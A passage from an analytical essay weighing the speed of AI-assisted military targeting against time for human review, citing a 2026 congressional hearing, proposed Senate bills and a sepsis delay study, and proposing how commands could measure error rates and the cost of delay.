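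A commander could answer that the comparison should be with the enemy's speed today, not with last decade's methods. That is a good reply for the launcher on the truck, but a much weaker one for buildings that have been listed in a database for years, where the main harm from delay is some loss of surprise.

Daily numbers in the busiest periods are also higher than the averages. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) quotes a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief about "2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". That is 500 a day, about 50% more than the average.

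### Warnings in Congress

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission took up this dispute in the House of Representatives at its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. According to Oliverio, they warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions, because targeting can move faster than people can authenticate the targets. The commission itself mentions the "erosion of meaningful human control" in its notice.

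Nobody on the witness list represented the Pentagon or a supplier, so the hearing did not test the warning against the commanders' case. The warning is still plausible. Hurried people in the experiments relied more on an AI's advice when they saw it before forming their own view, and Stanley's statement gives figures on speed but none on how long people spend reviewing a target.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) goes further and argues that target selection is already faster than validation, citing the strike on the school in Minab. One strike is weak evidence for that, because the error in the record predated the campaign by years.

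Lawmakers and campaigners have proposed several ways to protect the reviewer's time. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an advocacy group, proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for urgent defence. Five seconds may be long enough to stop an attack on what is visibly a bus, but it isn't long enough to open a second source.

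Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, one of six Senate proposals that Just Security compares, would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to people for additional review. That would focus reviewers' time where *q* is high, if the system's uncertainty is a good guide to its errors. But a confident answer based on an outdated record would not get that extra review. Just Security also points out that the bills don't specify how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs.

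### What to measure

No one can sensibly write that number into a bill while two quantities in the formula are unknown: how much is lost with each minute of delay, and how many errors the extra minutes reveal.

Researchers have estimated the harm of delay in medicine. Christopher Seymour and colleagues (2017) studied nearly 50,000 patients in New York State with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each additional hour that hospitals took to complete a set of urgent tests and treatments was associated with 4% higher odds of death. The study can't fully separate the effect of delay from other differences between patients, since doctors may move faster for those who are visibly sicker. But hospitals can weigh this estimate against the value of another test. No comparable figure seems to be public for air strikes or device recalls.

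An agency or a command could collect one by recording, for every verdict:

- when the verdict arrived, and when someone acted on it
- when each check began and ended, and what it found
- what happened during the wait, such as a target moving away or another patient suffering a burn
- whether the verdict later proved right, including for a random share of those that people rejected

About 385 fully investigated verdicts would be enough to estimate a 10% error rate to within three percentage points. An estimate of the share of errors the check catches would be less precise, because only about 38 of those verdicts would be wrong. If the estimate were 60%, it could be off by 16 points either way.

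The effects of haste and urgency would still be mixed together in the records, because people act fastest on the cases that look worst. Where a delay is harmless, the agency could separate them by choosing at random which verdicts to hold for an extra hour of checking. A military command could not ethically do this for a launcher about to fire, but it could randomly delay verdicts about buildings on next week's target list.

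If nearly all the fixed targets were still there and worth striking a day later, the argument for speed would apply mainly to moving targets. If the extra hour of checking exposed almost no errors, the witnesses in September would have to look for a remedy other than more time.
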